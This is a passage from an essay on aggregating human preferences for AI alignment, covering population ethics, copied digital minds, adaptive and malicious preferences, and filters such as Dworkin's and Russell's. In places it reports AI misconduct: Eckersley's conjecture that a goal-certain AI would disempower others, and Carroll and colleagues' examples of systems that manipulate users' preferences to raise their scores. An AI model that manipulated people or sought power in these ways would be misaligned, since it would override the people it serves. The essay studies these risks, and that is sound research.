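Each step is plausible, but the first three together imply that S is better than P, which contradicts the fourth, so we must reject at least one step. The three rules in the earlier table each conflict with a different step. Using the total means rejecting step 4, which leads to the repugnant conclusion. Using the average means rejecting step 1, because the million extra people lower it from 0.9 to about 0.01. Counting only the original thousand people means rejecting step 2, because equality takes away nearly everything they had.

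Redefining the neutral life doesn't seem to solve these problems. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* remarks that solving them does not essentially depend on exactly where the line between positive and negative welfare falls. The line still matters to Dee and Eli.

The theorem is a problem for the aggregate-preference goal, but also for a programmer who writes a theory of welfare into the machine by hand and for a government planning for the next century. It means that a designer who lets the AI rank futures with different people in them must give up a moral principle that many people hold.

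### Eckersley's uncertain objectives

Eckersley thinks this is already a practical problem for AI. A system that allocates doctors' time trades length of life against quality of life and fertility, and he argues that the impossibility theorems apply to the measures health services use to do this. Letting the AI learn its objective from human feedback does not solve the problem, because the result is still a complete ranking, and any complete ranking must violate one of the theorems' conditions. The choices of the people giving feedback also contain the same conflict. He considers it irresponsible to build in one of the unwelcome conclusions while people agree so little about which to accept. He concludes that high-stakes systems should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense.

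He proposes making the objective uncertain, and offers two ways to do it. In the first, the AI can decline to rank some pairs of outcomes. He proves that it must leave at least two of the steps undecided. With outcomes P to S, for example, an AI that accepted steps 1, 2 and 3 would have to rank S above P, so it could not leave only that pair undecided.

In the second, the AI gives each comparison a probability, such as 70% that one outcome is better than another. He proves a limit on how far it can respect everyone's intuitions. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four steps, so the chances of breaking each step must add up to at least 100%, and at least one step must have a chance of 25% or more. Step 3 is very hard to deny, and if the AI is certain of it, at least one of the other three must have a chance of a third or more of being broken.

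Eckersley also hopes that uncertainty will make powerful systems safer. He conjectures that an AI certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, and that one uncertain about its objective will leave them alone unless they threaten a wide range of goals.

He admits that the hardest question is how an unsure AI should act. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a better option, but he says none of these is ideal. If an AI runs an economy, even doing nothing affects who is born.

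Assigning probabilities to moral views allows more definite rules, but these rules can give different answers. Suppose that A leads to 100 births instead of two, with each life again rated 0.8. The total for A is then 81, against 2 for C. The AI is 90% confident that only Ann, Ben and Cal count, and 10% confident that the total is what matters. If it weights the scores by its confidence, A gets 9.0 and C gets 2.0, so it picks A while thinking it 90% likely that C is better. It would pick A at any confidence in the total above 1.25%. Shulman and Bostrom warn that, depending on how an agent handles moral uncertainty, it might spend all its resources on creating new minds even if it thinks this is unlikely to be the best use of those resources. They find it more plausible that the agent should set some aside for existing humans.

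One of Eckersley's suggestions is that the AI take the option most likely to be best if it leads by a clear margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Under that rule the AI would pick C, even if A led to a billion good lives. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much weight to give a large but doubtful moral claim against a small but probable one, and people disagree about that too. The AI also needs the probabilities, which Eckersley suggests learning from the guidance of many people. Those people would all be alive now, so the bias he warned about could return.

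I think his remedy is still worth having, because an AI that hesitates before filling the world with people or emptying it is safer than one that doesn't. The remedy reduces the damage a wrong moral assumption can do, but the designer still has to make several moral assumptions.

### Copies of Ann

The human population changes slowly, but a population of digital minds could change quickly. Digital minds are AI systems or simulations of human brains that have their own experiences and desires. Nobody knows whether they will exist, but if they do, copying them will be about as easy as copying any other software.

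Suppose Ann is a digital mind who copies herself before the AI makes its choice. Each copy has the same preferences as Ann and counts as much as she does.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben and Cal | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | C |
| With one copy of Ann | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | B |
| With two copies of Ann | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | A |

With two copies of Ann, the AI chooses her favourite option even though nobody has changed their mind. A person-affecting view does not prevent this, because the copies already exist when the AI chooses.

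Baum sees a dilemma between disenfranchising the AIs and disenfranchising everyone else. Refusing the AIs standing just because they would win the vote reminds him of apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* (an "em" is a simulated human brain) similarly predicts that giving each copy a vote would mean a huge restriction on making legal copies, which anyone rich enough to run them would probably want, and that otherwise most copies would have no vote.

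In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate their production. Their earlier paper suggests that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. If Ann and one copy have half a vote each, the totals return to 1.0, 1.7 and 2.0, and C wins again.

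Sharing one vote works well while the copies agree. But suppose Ann's copy spends ten years elsewhere and comes to rate A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.2. With half a vote each, C wins by 2.1 to 2.0. With a full vote each, B wins by 2.7 to 2.2. The copy could fairly say that she is now a different person and should have a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether even an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the old one. An AI that counts people has to answer this question, and data about what the copies want cannot answer it.

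Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. On that view, a copy's pain matters as much as the original's, even if her vote doesn't count as much. They accept this difference, arguing that two beings can have the same moral status and still receive different political rights for practical reasons, such as to remove the incentive to copy oneself illegally. This seems sensible to me, although it is hard on the copy, who did not choose how she came to exist.

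### Minds built to be satisfied

Copying a digital mind reproduces preferences that already exist, but a designer could also create minds with new preferences. Shulman and Bostrom observe that some of these would be trivially easy to satisfy. They imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or one that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once.

In an additional option, D, the AI uses all its resources to create a million minds that want fourteen stars. Ann, Ben and Cal get 0 each, and the new minds get 1 each. D's total is 1,000,000 and its average is just short of 1, so it wins easily under the total and average rules. Only the person-affecting rule gives D a score of 0, but even that rule counts the minds once they exist. If somebody has already built a million minds that want the red button pressed, and the AI will press it only under A, then A wins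 by about a million.

Excluding silly preferences would probably not solve this problem. Some philosophers already exclude them for human beings, and their standard example is a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give digital minds ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and achievement, and then fulfil them in virtual reality using few resources. A rule that counts these wishes in humans would probably count them in digital minds too.

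It is harder to say what building a mind with very strong preferences would involve, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. "Stronger than a human's" means nothing until someone puts the two minds on a common scale. A scale that gives every mind equal weight would stop such a mind from dominating, but Shulman and Bostrom object that it might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a person. A scale that lets one mind's preferences outweigh everyone else's allows what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster.

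The Effective Altruism Forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two threats, a single mind that outweighs a human and a crowd of minds that collectively outweigh humans. The distinction matters morally because three copies of Ann are three people with three lives to lose. Summing preferences erases it, since three Anns with a weight of 1 each add the same amount to the total as one Ann with a weight of 3.

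Shulman and Bostrom think that humans and digital minds could share the world very comfortably. They estimate that if digital minds got 99.99% of all resources and humans got 0.01%, the result would be about 99.99% as good as possible by the standard of total welfare. It might also be over 90% as good as possible for ordinary humans, because the economy would be so much larger. This compromise is attractive, but an AI that strictly maximised total welfare would reject it to gain the last 0.01%. Its designers would have to build in the compromise for some reason other than maximising total welfare.

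### Changing the result by changing the population

If the result depends on who is in the population, anyone who can change the population can change the result. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) calls any such action manipulation if it shifts the aggregate in the actor's favour. Its most extreme example is killing everyone who disagrees with you. Suppose Ann wants option A, and Ben and Cal oppose it. Ann can get A by making two copies of herself or by having Ben and Cal murdered, and an AI that counts whoever is alive treats the two methods alike.

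Baum imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. When the first country is about to finish an AI that will serve all living humans, the second kills everyone in the first, and the AI then serves the survivors. He admits that laws against murder make this unlikely in ordinary times, but he worries that a sufficiently powerful AI could tempt states to extreme measures.

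Past killing has already changed whose preferences are counted. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, they would make up a much larger share of humanity, perhaps a large majority in the Americas. Because they tend to place more value on nonhuman nature and future generations, the world's combined preferences would lean further that way. An AI that counts only the preferences of living people would preserve this effect of the genocide. Governments have also shaped populations by influencing births, and Baum cites Israel's policies to maintain a Jewish majority and the forced sterilisation of minorities in many countries. Mass-producing AIs whose preferences count could change the population much faster.

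A designer could try to prevent all this by fixing the list on a certain date, so that later deaths and copies make no difference. That would remove much of the incentive but leave a strong one to act before the date. It would also exclude everyone born afterwards, who would be most of the people a long-lived AI serves.

Banning all manipulation is also impossible, because Baum's definition is broad enough to include the campaign for women's suffrage and the teaching of ethics. It also covers Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion of creating a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to protect human beings. Telling good manipulation from bad therefore requires a standard, and Baum considers three: whether the existing collective process approves of the action, whether the action improves the way the process counts people, and whether it is right according to some independent moral theory.

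He tests the three standards on a murder committed in a dictatorship to sway an AI. The murder doesn't count as wrong under the first standard, because no collective process made the country's laws. It doesn't under the second either if only living people have standing, because the victim no longer has standing and the AI still counts everyone it should. The murder can count as wrong only under the third standard, an independent moral theory.

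## Uninformed and adapted preferences

Once a designer has decided who counts, the AI has to find out what each person prefers. The table of Ann, Ben and Cal doesn't show where their ratings came from. The AI might have watched what they chose, asked what they wanted, or worked out what would be good for them, and each method could have produced different ratings.

### What a rating could measure

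Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned her preferences by recording how she drives would speed, while one that used a questionnaire would save energy. Both methods are easy to build, and either could be said to find out what she really wants. People often sincerely disagree with their own behaviour, though she may think that only other people should slow down. Baum considers letting the designer use whichever method gives the better result, much as a government can make organ donation the default and let people opt out. But to know which result is better, the designer would first have to settle the moral question that learning from her was supposed to avoid.

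The problem affects far more than one driver. Some of the 41 studies of time preference from the last section were based on observed behaviour and others on surveys, which may partly explain why their discount rates differed so widely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "elicited preferences" for what a designer collects in these ways, as distinct from two things the designer might hope to learn. A person's welfare preferences concern only how her own life goes. Her all-things-considered preferences are her judgements about what would be best overall, including for moral reasons. Suppose a company asks people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers is a reasonable way to measure how much people would enjoy the chatbot, but a poor way to measure whether they think the company should release it, because the company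 didn't ask them about the copyright holders.

The difference can change the winner in the example. For his own life, Ben rates B at 0.7 and C at 1. If the AI asks him which is best overall, he might swap the two numbers because C is so hard on Ann. B would then beat C by 2.0 to 1.7.

It is not obvious which of Ben's answers should count. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, imagines someone who would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest than get an important boost to her career, even if she doesn't think saving the forest would make her own life go better. If the AI counts only her well-being, it ignores something she cares about more than her job. If it counts everything she cares about as part of her well-being, Sobel argues, it penalises her for her altruism, because part of her share of influence goes to the forest while a selfish neighbour's goes entirely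 to himself. Sobel's solution, which he calls the autonomy principle, is to let each person, once informed, decide which of her concerns should receive the weight she is due. This rule is appealing, but it rests on a moral view about how to take people into account.

### Correcting a false belief

Behaviour also reflects people's mistakes, and an AI can't separate the mistakes from the preferences by observation alone. Gabriel notes that many different sets of preferences would make the same behaviour optimal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result showing that the data even fit a person who is reliably trying to get what she least wants. The AI therefore needs assumptions about the mistakes people make before it can learn their preferences.

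A common remedy is to use idealised preferences, which are the preferences people would have with better information, clearer reasoning or more reflection. The economist John Harsanyi defends a version of this in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He distinguishes a person's "manifest" preferences, which show in behaviour, from their "true" preferences, which they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought that saying a man "wants something bad for him" makes sense only if it means that the man's own deeper preferences conflict with what he is trying to get. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is also based on what people would want if they had grown up further together.

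Suppose Cal rates C at 1 because he thinks it will bring a hospital to his town. In fact, C puts the hospital in the next town, and B puts one in Cal's. If he knew this, he would rate A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.6. The totals would be 1.0 for A, 2.1 for B and 1.6 for C, so B would win instead of C.

In this case the correction is neutral. Cal wants a hospital nearby, and he wanted C only as a means to it. The AI takes no view on whether he should care about hospitals, and it would make the same correction for someone who wanted a casino. If it left his rating alone, it would be giving him something he never wanted. Gabriel points out that idealising requires a "corrective lens or filter", so the AI is no longer only reporting what it observes. But correcting a mistake about where a hospital is doesn't require a moral theory.

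It is less convincing when reflection would change Cal's goals. Suppose Ann favours A for religious reasons, and ten years of reading and discussion would convert Cal to her religion. He would then rate the options as she does.

| Which Cal the AI consults | Cal's ratings of A, B, C | Totals for A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal as he is | 0, 0.6, 1 | 1.0, 1.7, 2.0 | C |
| Cal with the facts about the hospitals | 0, 1, 0.6 | 1.0, 2.1, 1.6 | B |
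| Cal after ten years of reflection | 1, 0.4, 0 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | A |

Any of the three options can win, depending on when the AI stops the reflection. The converted Cal would say that he had learned something important, while the present Cal might say that ten years of reading clever books had cost him his good sense. Whether the reflection corrected a mistake or introduced one depends on whether Ann's religion is true. An AI that has to decide which happened must take a side on the kind of question it was supposed to leave to people.

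Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning from "genuine" value change, such as drift or the deliberate adoption of a new way of life, which leaves a person's preferences no better informed than before. A defender of neutrality could therefore correct beliefs about means and leave goals alone. This is probably the most neutral form of idealisation, but new facts can change goals too. When Ann read about battery cages and began to care about hens, she may have discovered what she had always valued, or she may have started to value something new. It is hard to see what evidence would show which happened. Leaving goals alone also preserves any that came from prejudice or bullying, and many people would object to that on moral grounds.

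### How to reflect, and for how long

A designer who wants the AI to do more than correct beliefs about means has to decide what the reflection involves, including which information to use. Some of that information comes only from experience. In his chapter of the same collection, the philosopher Jon Elster discusses a farm worker who doesn't want to move to the city but might like it once he lived there. The AI could give more weight to people who have tried both. Elster worries that someone raised in the countryside every second year would have better information but less character. The AI would then be consulting a different person from the one whose preferences it set out to satisfy.

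The designer must also decide whether people reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky wanted them to reflect together, partly because he expected this to provide "social forces contributing to niceness". Baum replies that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. Nobody knows which method would make people nicer, but a designer who chooses group reflection for this reason has decided that niceness is an improvement before the AI has consulted anyone's preferences.

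The designer must also decide what to do with contradictions that survive reflection. Supporters of CEV hope that enough reflection would resolve the conflicts within each person's preferences, but it might not. After years of thought, Cal could still believe both that the town needs more houses and that nobody should build any near his. The AI would then need a rule for choosing between the two beliefs.

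Baum's larger doubt is whether reflection improves people's views at all. His example is Benatar, who presumably did not think that humanity should die out until he had reasoned carefully about it. Baum counts this as a case in which the idealised view is worse than common sense. He admits that it may be an outlier, and Benatar could reply that in his case reflection worked perfectly. To disagree with Benatar, a designer needs a standard for telling good results of reflection from bad ones, and that standard can't come from the reflection itself. (Later sections take up whether reflection would remove cruelty, and whether people's own views about how to reflect could guide the process.)

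### The fox and the grapes

Someone can be well informed and thoughtful but also resigned. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster points out that if we go by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, meaning that people have unintentionally reshaped them to fit their limited options.

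Adapted preferences can hide serious deprivation. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a person with a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone more fortunate. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a similar point. In their introduction, Sen and Williams add that people under a severely oppressive government may lack the courage even to desire freedom.

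Suppose Cal now knows all the facts, and B's main attraction is free schooling for adults. His family could not afford to send him to school, and he long ago stopped wanting an education. He therefore rates B at 0.6 and C at 1. If he had grown up with the chance to go to school, he would have rated B at 1 and C at 0.6. These are the same numbers as in the hospital case, so C wins if the AI uses his ratings as they are, and B wins if it corrects them. But here there is no false belief to correct. If the AI leaves his ratings alone, he misses out on schooling now because he missed out on it as a child. If it changes them, it relies on a view about what he should want, or at least about what he should have been free to want.

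Elster tries to avoid this dilemma by judging how a desire arose instead of what it is for. A Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want little may end up with the same preferences as someone who has given up. According to Elster, the Stoic's preferences are his own, while adaptation happens without a person's awareness. Adaptation also differs from learning because it tends to reverse when the old options return. Elster suggests that losing some options may make a person indifferent between things but should not reverse their order, so a reversal is a warning sign. In his example, a free civilian would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. If, once inside, he would rather be a guard than a free man, the camp has probably distorted his preferences.

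An AI that knew enough about people's lives might be able to apply this test. But the test identifies preferences to distrust without supplying better ones. What Cal would have wanted with a different childhood depends on which childhood the AI imagines, since a village school might have given him different tastes from an expensive private school. Elster also admits that he has no criterion for when a desire is fully a person's own, only a long list of ways it can fail to be.

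Even with such a criterion, the AI would need to know how much autonomy matters compared with satisfaction. Elster illustrates this with the Industrial Revolution, assuming for the sake of argument that it raised people's hopes faster than their living standards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a villager in 1750 rates his life at 9. A century later, his descendant in a mill town rates hers at 7 because she wants so much more, and she would rate his at 4. She would never go back, but an AI maximising satisfaction in 1750 would have kept everyone in the village. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks that the freedom to want more can be worth some frustration, and that we should not solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. He may well be right, but someone who prefers the contented village disagrees with him about values and may have all the facts right.

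### The case for counting actual desires

Given these difficulties, perhaps the AI should not correct anybody's preferences. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends the theory that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they actually want, whatever it is. The theory counts only basic desires, those for things for their own sake. It adds up the satisfied ones, weighted by intensity, and subtracts the frustrated ones.

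In one of his cases, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Quenching his thirst is good for him in one respect, but the illness that follows will frustrate many of his other desires. The theory therefore implies that drinking is bad for him overall, without appealing to what he would want if he were better informed.

This suggests a simpler way to handle Cal and the hospital. The AI needs to know that Cal wants treatment close to home, and to predict correctly which option provides it. It can do this by correcting its own beliefs about the options, without imagining an informed Cal. That avoids much of the trouble with idealisation, as long as the AI can tell what Cal wants for its own sake from what he wants as a means.

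Heathwood gives a similar account of desires that advertisers create. His example is a sleepless man who watches late-night television and comes to long for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. Such a man will often no longer want the device when it arrives, and on Heathwood's theory people gain nothing from getting what they have stopped wanting. But if he is delighted with it, the theory implies that he is better off, and Heathwood accepts this on anti-paternalist grounds. Some would say that the desire was never really the man's own, but Heathwood argues that this can only mean it conflicts with his other desires.

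He does not discuss adaptive preferences by name, but he comes close in a footnote. He says that someone who will never be able to afford fancy dinners and symphony tickets is probably better off keeping a taste for mashed potatoes and background music. This is sensible for a person with a fixed budget, but more troubling as a policy for an AI that runs an economy, because the AI helps decide who can afford the symphony. If it gave people less because poverty had led them to want less, it would keep them poor.

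Heathwood's theory does not commit him to such a policy, because it is about what is good for a person, and he insists that conclusions about what anyone ought to do require further principles. He suspects that the theory is false because it counts desires about remote events that never affect a person's life, while many philosophers reject it because of the defective desires he tries to explain. So an AI that counts only actual desires would be taking one side in a long-running dispute about what is good for people.

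### When the AI changes what people want

An AI told to maximise the total in the table could also change the ratings. If it persuades Ann to see things as Ben does, C scores 3.0, the highest total possible. If it persuades Ben and Cal to agree with Ann, A scores 3.0. The goal gives the AI no reason to prefer either outcome, so the result might depend on who is easier to persuade.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, study this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most alignment methods assume that a person scores outcomes in one fixed way. In the paper's model, the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter. A policy is clearly best if it ranks first by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, but often no such policy exists.

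Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the idea and scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. If the AI adds up his scores as they come in, the total is positive from the third showing on, so the AI does best by converting him over any period longer than two steps. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive.

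The AI could instead judge everything by Bob's original preferences. This protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts learning, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories permanently, even if he would otherwise have outgrown them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot may then encourage those habits even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

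"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of defining the AI's goal and finds serious flaws in all of them. Some give the AI reasons to influence people in ways that seem wrong, while others require so much caution that in many situations the AI can do nothing at all. Whether influence seems wrong can also depend on details that the preference scores leave out. Suppose the AI offers Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. His scores could be the same as in a case where the influence seems wrong, but many people would want the AI to go ahead with the lessons. The scores don't distinguish education from corruption, so the designer has to get that distinction from somewhere else.

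An AI might also produce adaptive preferences on a large scale. Another of the paper's examples is Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits, leaving her eating badly but content. Elster thought rulers could make their subjects satisfied with little only if they weren't trying to. But a system that learns by trial and error could lower people's hopes without planning to, if people with lower hopes give it better scores.

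Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of which wishes should count when a person's wishes change. When Alice asks a good friend for the fast food she once swore off, the friend might buy it or might talk her out of it, depending partly on what the friend thinks is good for her.

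## Malicious preferences

A person can be well informed and thoughtful and still want someone else to suffer. Correcting false beliefs doesn't remove such a preference, so an AI told to satisfy everyone's preferences has to decide how much weight to give it.

Suppose the AI could torment one person in front of a crowd. The victim would lose 1 unit of preference satisfaction, and each spectator would gain 0.001 from enjoying the show. As with the murderous believers in Russell's example, 1,001 spectators are enough to outweigh the victim's loss. The AI could count the spectators' pleasure in full, count it at a reduced rate, or ignore it.

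### Counting cruelty in full

The case for counting every preference is that the AI then needs no list of bad pleasures. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) surveys the debate over objectionable preferences and cites the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who held that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. Smart thought sadism repels people because sadists in our world always do harm, and the total already includes that harm.

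Critics reply that the source of a person's satisfaction matters as well as the amount. Chang retells Amartya Sen's example of two people, one richer than the other. In one outcome, the government gives some of the richer person's wealth to the poorer one. In another, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for fun. Sen stipulates that each person is equally satisfied in both outcomes, so an AI that considers only how satisfied people are must treat the outcomes as equally good.

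The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting malicious preferences in full by arguing that they would outweigh the suffering they cause only in unrealistic cases. He conceded that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. He also argued that people learn their moral principles for ordinary life, so their intuitions are a poor guide to cases they will never encounter.

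Hare is right that other preferences will usually outweigh sadistic ones when all are counted. Victims tend to lose far more than anyone else gains, and many bystanders are horrified. If the victim loses 1, 900 of the 1,001 spectators gain 0.001 each, and the other 101 are distressed enough to lose 0.01 each, the torment produces a net loss of 1.11.

But Chang points out that even if the persecutors' desires are not intense, the total will favour persecution when there are enough persecutors for each victim, and the ratio required may be realistic if the victims are few. Hare also suggested that it is better to frustrate harmful desires in the hope that people will give them up. Chang answers that genocide would be no more acceptable if the hatred turned out to be permanent.

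Chang adds the more ordinary cases of racist preferences, which could tip a close decision towards segregation, and xenophobic ones, which could tip it towards immigration restrictions. In 1984 the US Supreme Court refused to let prejudice count in this way, ruling that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race.

Hare's reply is also weaker for a powerful AI than for a government. A government mostly deals with cases as they arise, whereas an AI that maximises total preference satisfaction has a reason to search for unusual arrangements that score well, such as one victim and a worldwide broadcast.

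### Discounting and deleting

Discounting malicious preferences only raises the number of spectators needed for the total to favor the torment. If their pleasure counts at a tenth of its full weight, it takes 10,001 spectators, and at a hundredth, it takes 100,001. Chang therefore concludes that the filter has to exclude such preferences entirely. Discounting is an option only for a designer who thinks that a large enough crowd would justify the torment.

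The political philosopher Robert Goodin coined the term "laundering" for correcting, discounting or deleting preferences before adding them up. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, observes that a total doesn't show whether a starving man's satisfaction came from food or from indulging his sadism. The usual remedy is to give people rights that protect them from other people's preferences. Goodin considers this retreat from utility to rights premature, because one could filter the preferences first.

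According to Chang, Goodin thinks the decision process itself justifies filtering, since choosing to aggregate preferences already affects which ones can count. This would help a defender of neutrality a great deal, because if the filter followed from the goal, the designer would not have to add a moral view. But whether it follows depends on the reason for aggregating preferences.

Harsanyi gave one such reason in a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in their collection. He argued that the total should use people's "true" preferences, but should exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice even where these are someone's true preferences. He reasoned that people's moral commitments to one another rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of malice. In his view, the malicious person still belongs to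 the moral community, "but not with his whole personality", and the hostile part of him has no claim to be considered.

This is a good argument for anyone who aggregates preferences out of goodwill, but there are other reasons to aggregate them. One that Chang discusses is that the right principles are those self-interested people would choose if they did not know their own desires or abilities. Such people might well want sadistic preferences to count, since any of them could turn out to be a sadist. The philosopher Eric Rakowski objected that a utilitarianism without external preferences "forsakes its motivating idea", and Chang replies that this depends on what the motivating idea is. An instruction to satisfy human preferences doesn't include either reason for aggregating them, so the designer has to supply one.

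### Deleting every preference about other people

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed the broadest filter. He would count only personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and exclude external preferences, which concern what other people get. In an example that Chang quotes, a white law school applicant may favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

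His reason was that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. People's chances of getting what they want would then depend on how much others like or respect them, as well as on competing demands for the same resources. The argument has some merit, since an AI that counts the sympathy of a popular man's fifty friends gives his headache more weight than a lonely man's identical one.

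The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that ignoring external preferences would be undercounting, because it denies equal concern to the people who hold them. Chang agrees with Dworkin's filter but thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, because counting the friends' sympathy looks like counting something twice only if one has already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase "double counting" only as a summary of his argument.

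Dworkin's fuller argument concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Dworkin argued that a rule that weighs everyone's preferences equally can't be neutral about this preference, because it contradicts the rule. Chang thinks this overstates the conflict. A utilitarian can reject Nazism and still count the Nazi's frustration without contradicting himself, although he then becomes a kind of pollster who carries out political views because they are popular, even though he believes they are false. Dworkin's argument would also exclude the preferences of people who hold an egalitarian theory such as John Rawls's, since that theory is also a rival to utilitarianism.

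A filter on all external preferences removes kindness along with malice. In the spectator case, it removes the horror of the 101 as well as the pleasure of the 900. It also removes concern for animals. If Ann's worry about battery cages raises her rating of B to 0.8, B beats C by 2.1 to 2.0, but the filter returns her rating to 0.4 and C wins. A hen without standing would then get no protection from the AI, because the human concern that was supposed to provide it no longer counts.

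Dworkin also excluded choices about one's own life that depend on external preferences, such as wanting less of something so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner would then have to ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. He would amend the rule to count people's moral views where they shape their own lives and ignore them where they concern how others live. Under that rule, a planner would count a person's wish not to come across pornography in the street but ignore their wish that other adults not look at it.

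This is a clear improvement, but it is hard to say which preferences concern only a person's own life. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined "good", and that a broad enough definition turns every external preference into a personal one. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they find knowing about a minority's presence "very disagreeable". Their discomfort is part of their own lives, just like the discomfort of someone who walks past an obscene poster. A designer who counts one discomfort and excludes the other needs a view about which discomforts people may fairly ask others to relieve.

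Sen and Williams suggest that rights could provide such a view. In their example, Mr A doesn't want to read a certain book, but he wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. They argue that the stronger desire need not matter more morally, because he may have a right to decide what he reads but has no right to decide what she reads. That seems correct, but it brings back the rights that Goodin had hoped to do without.

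### Deleting only hostile preferences

Russell's advice to "zero out" sadism and envy is a narrower filter. His slides describe its target as negative altruism, and they also list pride. One way to make this precise is to split a person's rating into two parts:

Ann's rating = Ann's own welfare + k × Ben's welfare

Suppose k is the weight Ann gives to Ben's wellbeing. She is kind to him if k is positive and gains from his suffering if k is negative. Russell's filter would set negative values of k to zero and leave other values unchanged, so it would preserve kindness and concern for animals.

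Filtering out malicious preferences also leaves some prejudice in place. Chang imagines a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do. Suppose a university place is worth 1 to a black applicant and 0.8 to a white one, and that 1,000 white residents each gain 0.0005 if the black applicant gets it and 0.001 if the white one does. The total is 1.5 if the place goes to the black applicant and 1.8 if it goes to the white one. Nobody wishes anyone harm, so the filter deletes nothing, and the black applicant loses the place because of race despite standing to benefit more from it.

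The filter can also delete preferences that many people would defend, because a negative k can reflect rivalry, a wish to punish or justified anger as well as malice. A man who wants his burglar jailed gains from the burglar's loss, so his k is negative. A tenant who resents her landlord's wealth also has a negative k, whether she is merely envious or the landlord has cheated her. A chess player who wants to beat her rival may have one too, if part of what she wants is the rival's disappointment.

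*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. It reports that a general, unconditional wish to do serious harm to others is rare in humans, but that spite towards outgroups is more widespread and seems to have played a large part in genocides. The wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is found everywhere. A filter for hostility would therefore often flag the preferences of people who think they are asking for justice.

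Counting the desire to punish only where punishment deters might preserve what is useful in it, but would replace what people want with a theory of what punishment is for. A 2019 review cited by the Center on Long-Term Risk found that people don't seem to think about deterrence when they take revenge, and may take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. The organisation hopes to make AI systems less spiteful while leaving them able to punish uncooperative behaviour, but says it still needs a clear account of the difference between spite and such punishment.

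Harsanyi had the same difficulty. In a footnote he credits the philosopher Leonard Nelson with a general distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but regrets that Nelson gave no clear criterion for it. A satisfactory theory of this distinction, he wrote, "would be a major step forward in utilitarian moral philosophy". Almost any theory can handle the sadist in the crowd, but the burglar's victim and the tenant are harder cases because people disagree about what wrongdoers deserve and which inequalities are unfair.

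### Ann's pleasure in Ben's humiliation

Even when everyone agrees on which preference to delete, the result depends on how the AI deletes it. Suppose 0.7 of Ann's rating of A is pleasure at Ben's humiliation, and the other 0.3 comes from what she likes about A for herself.

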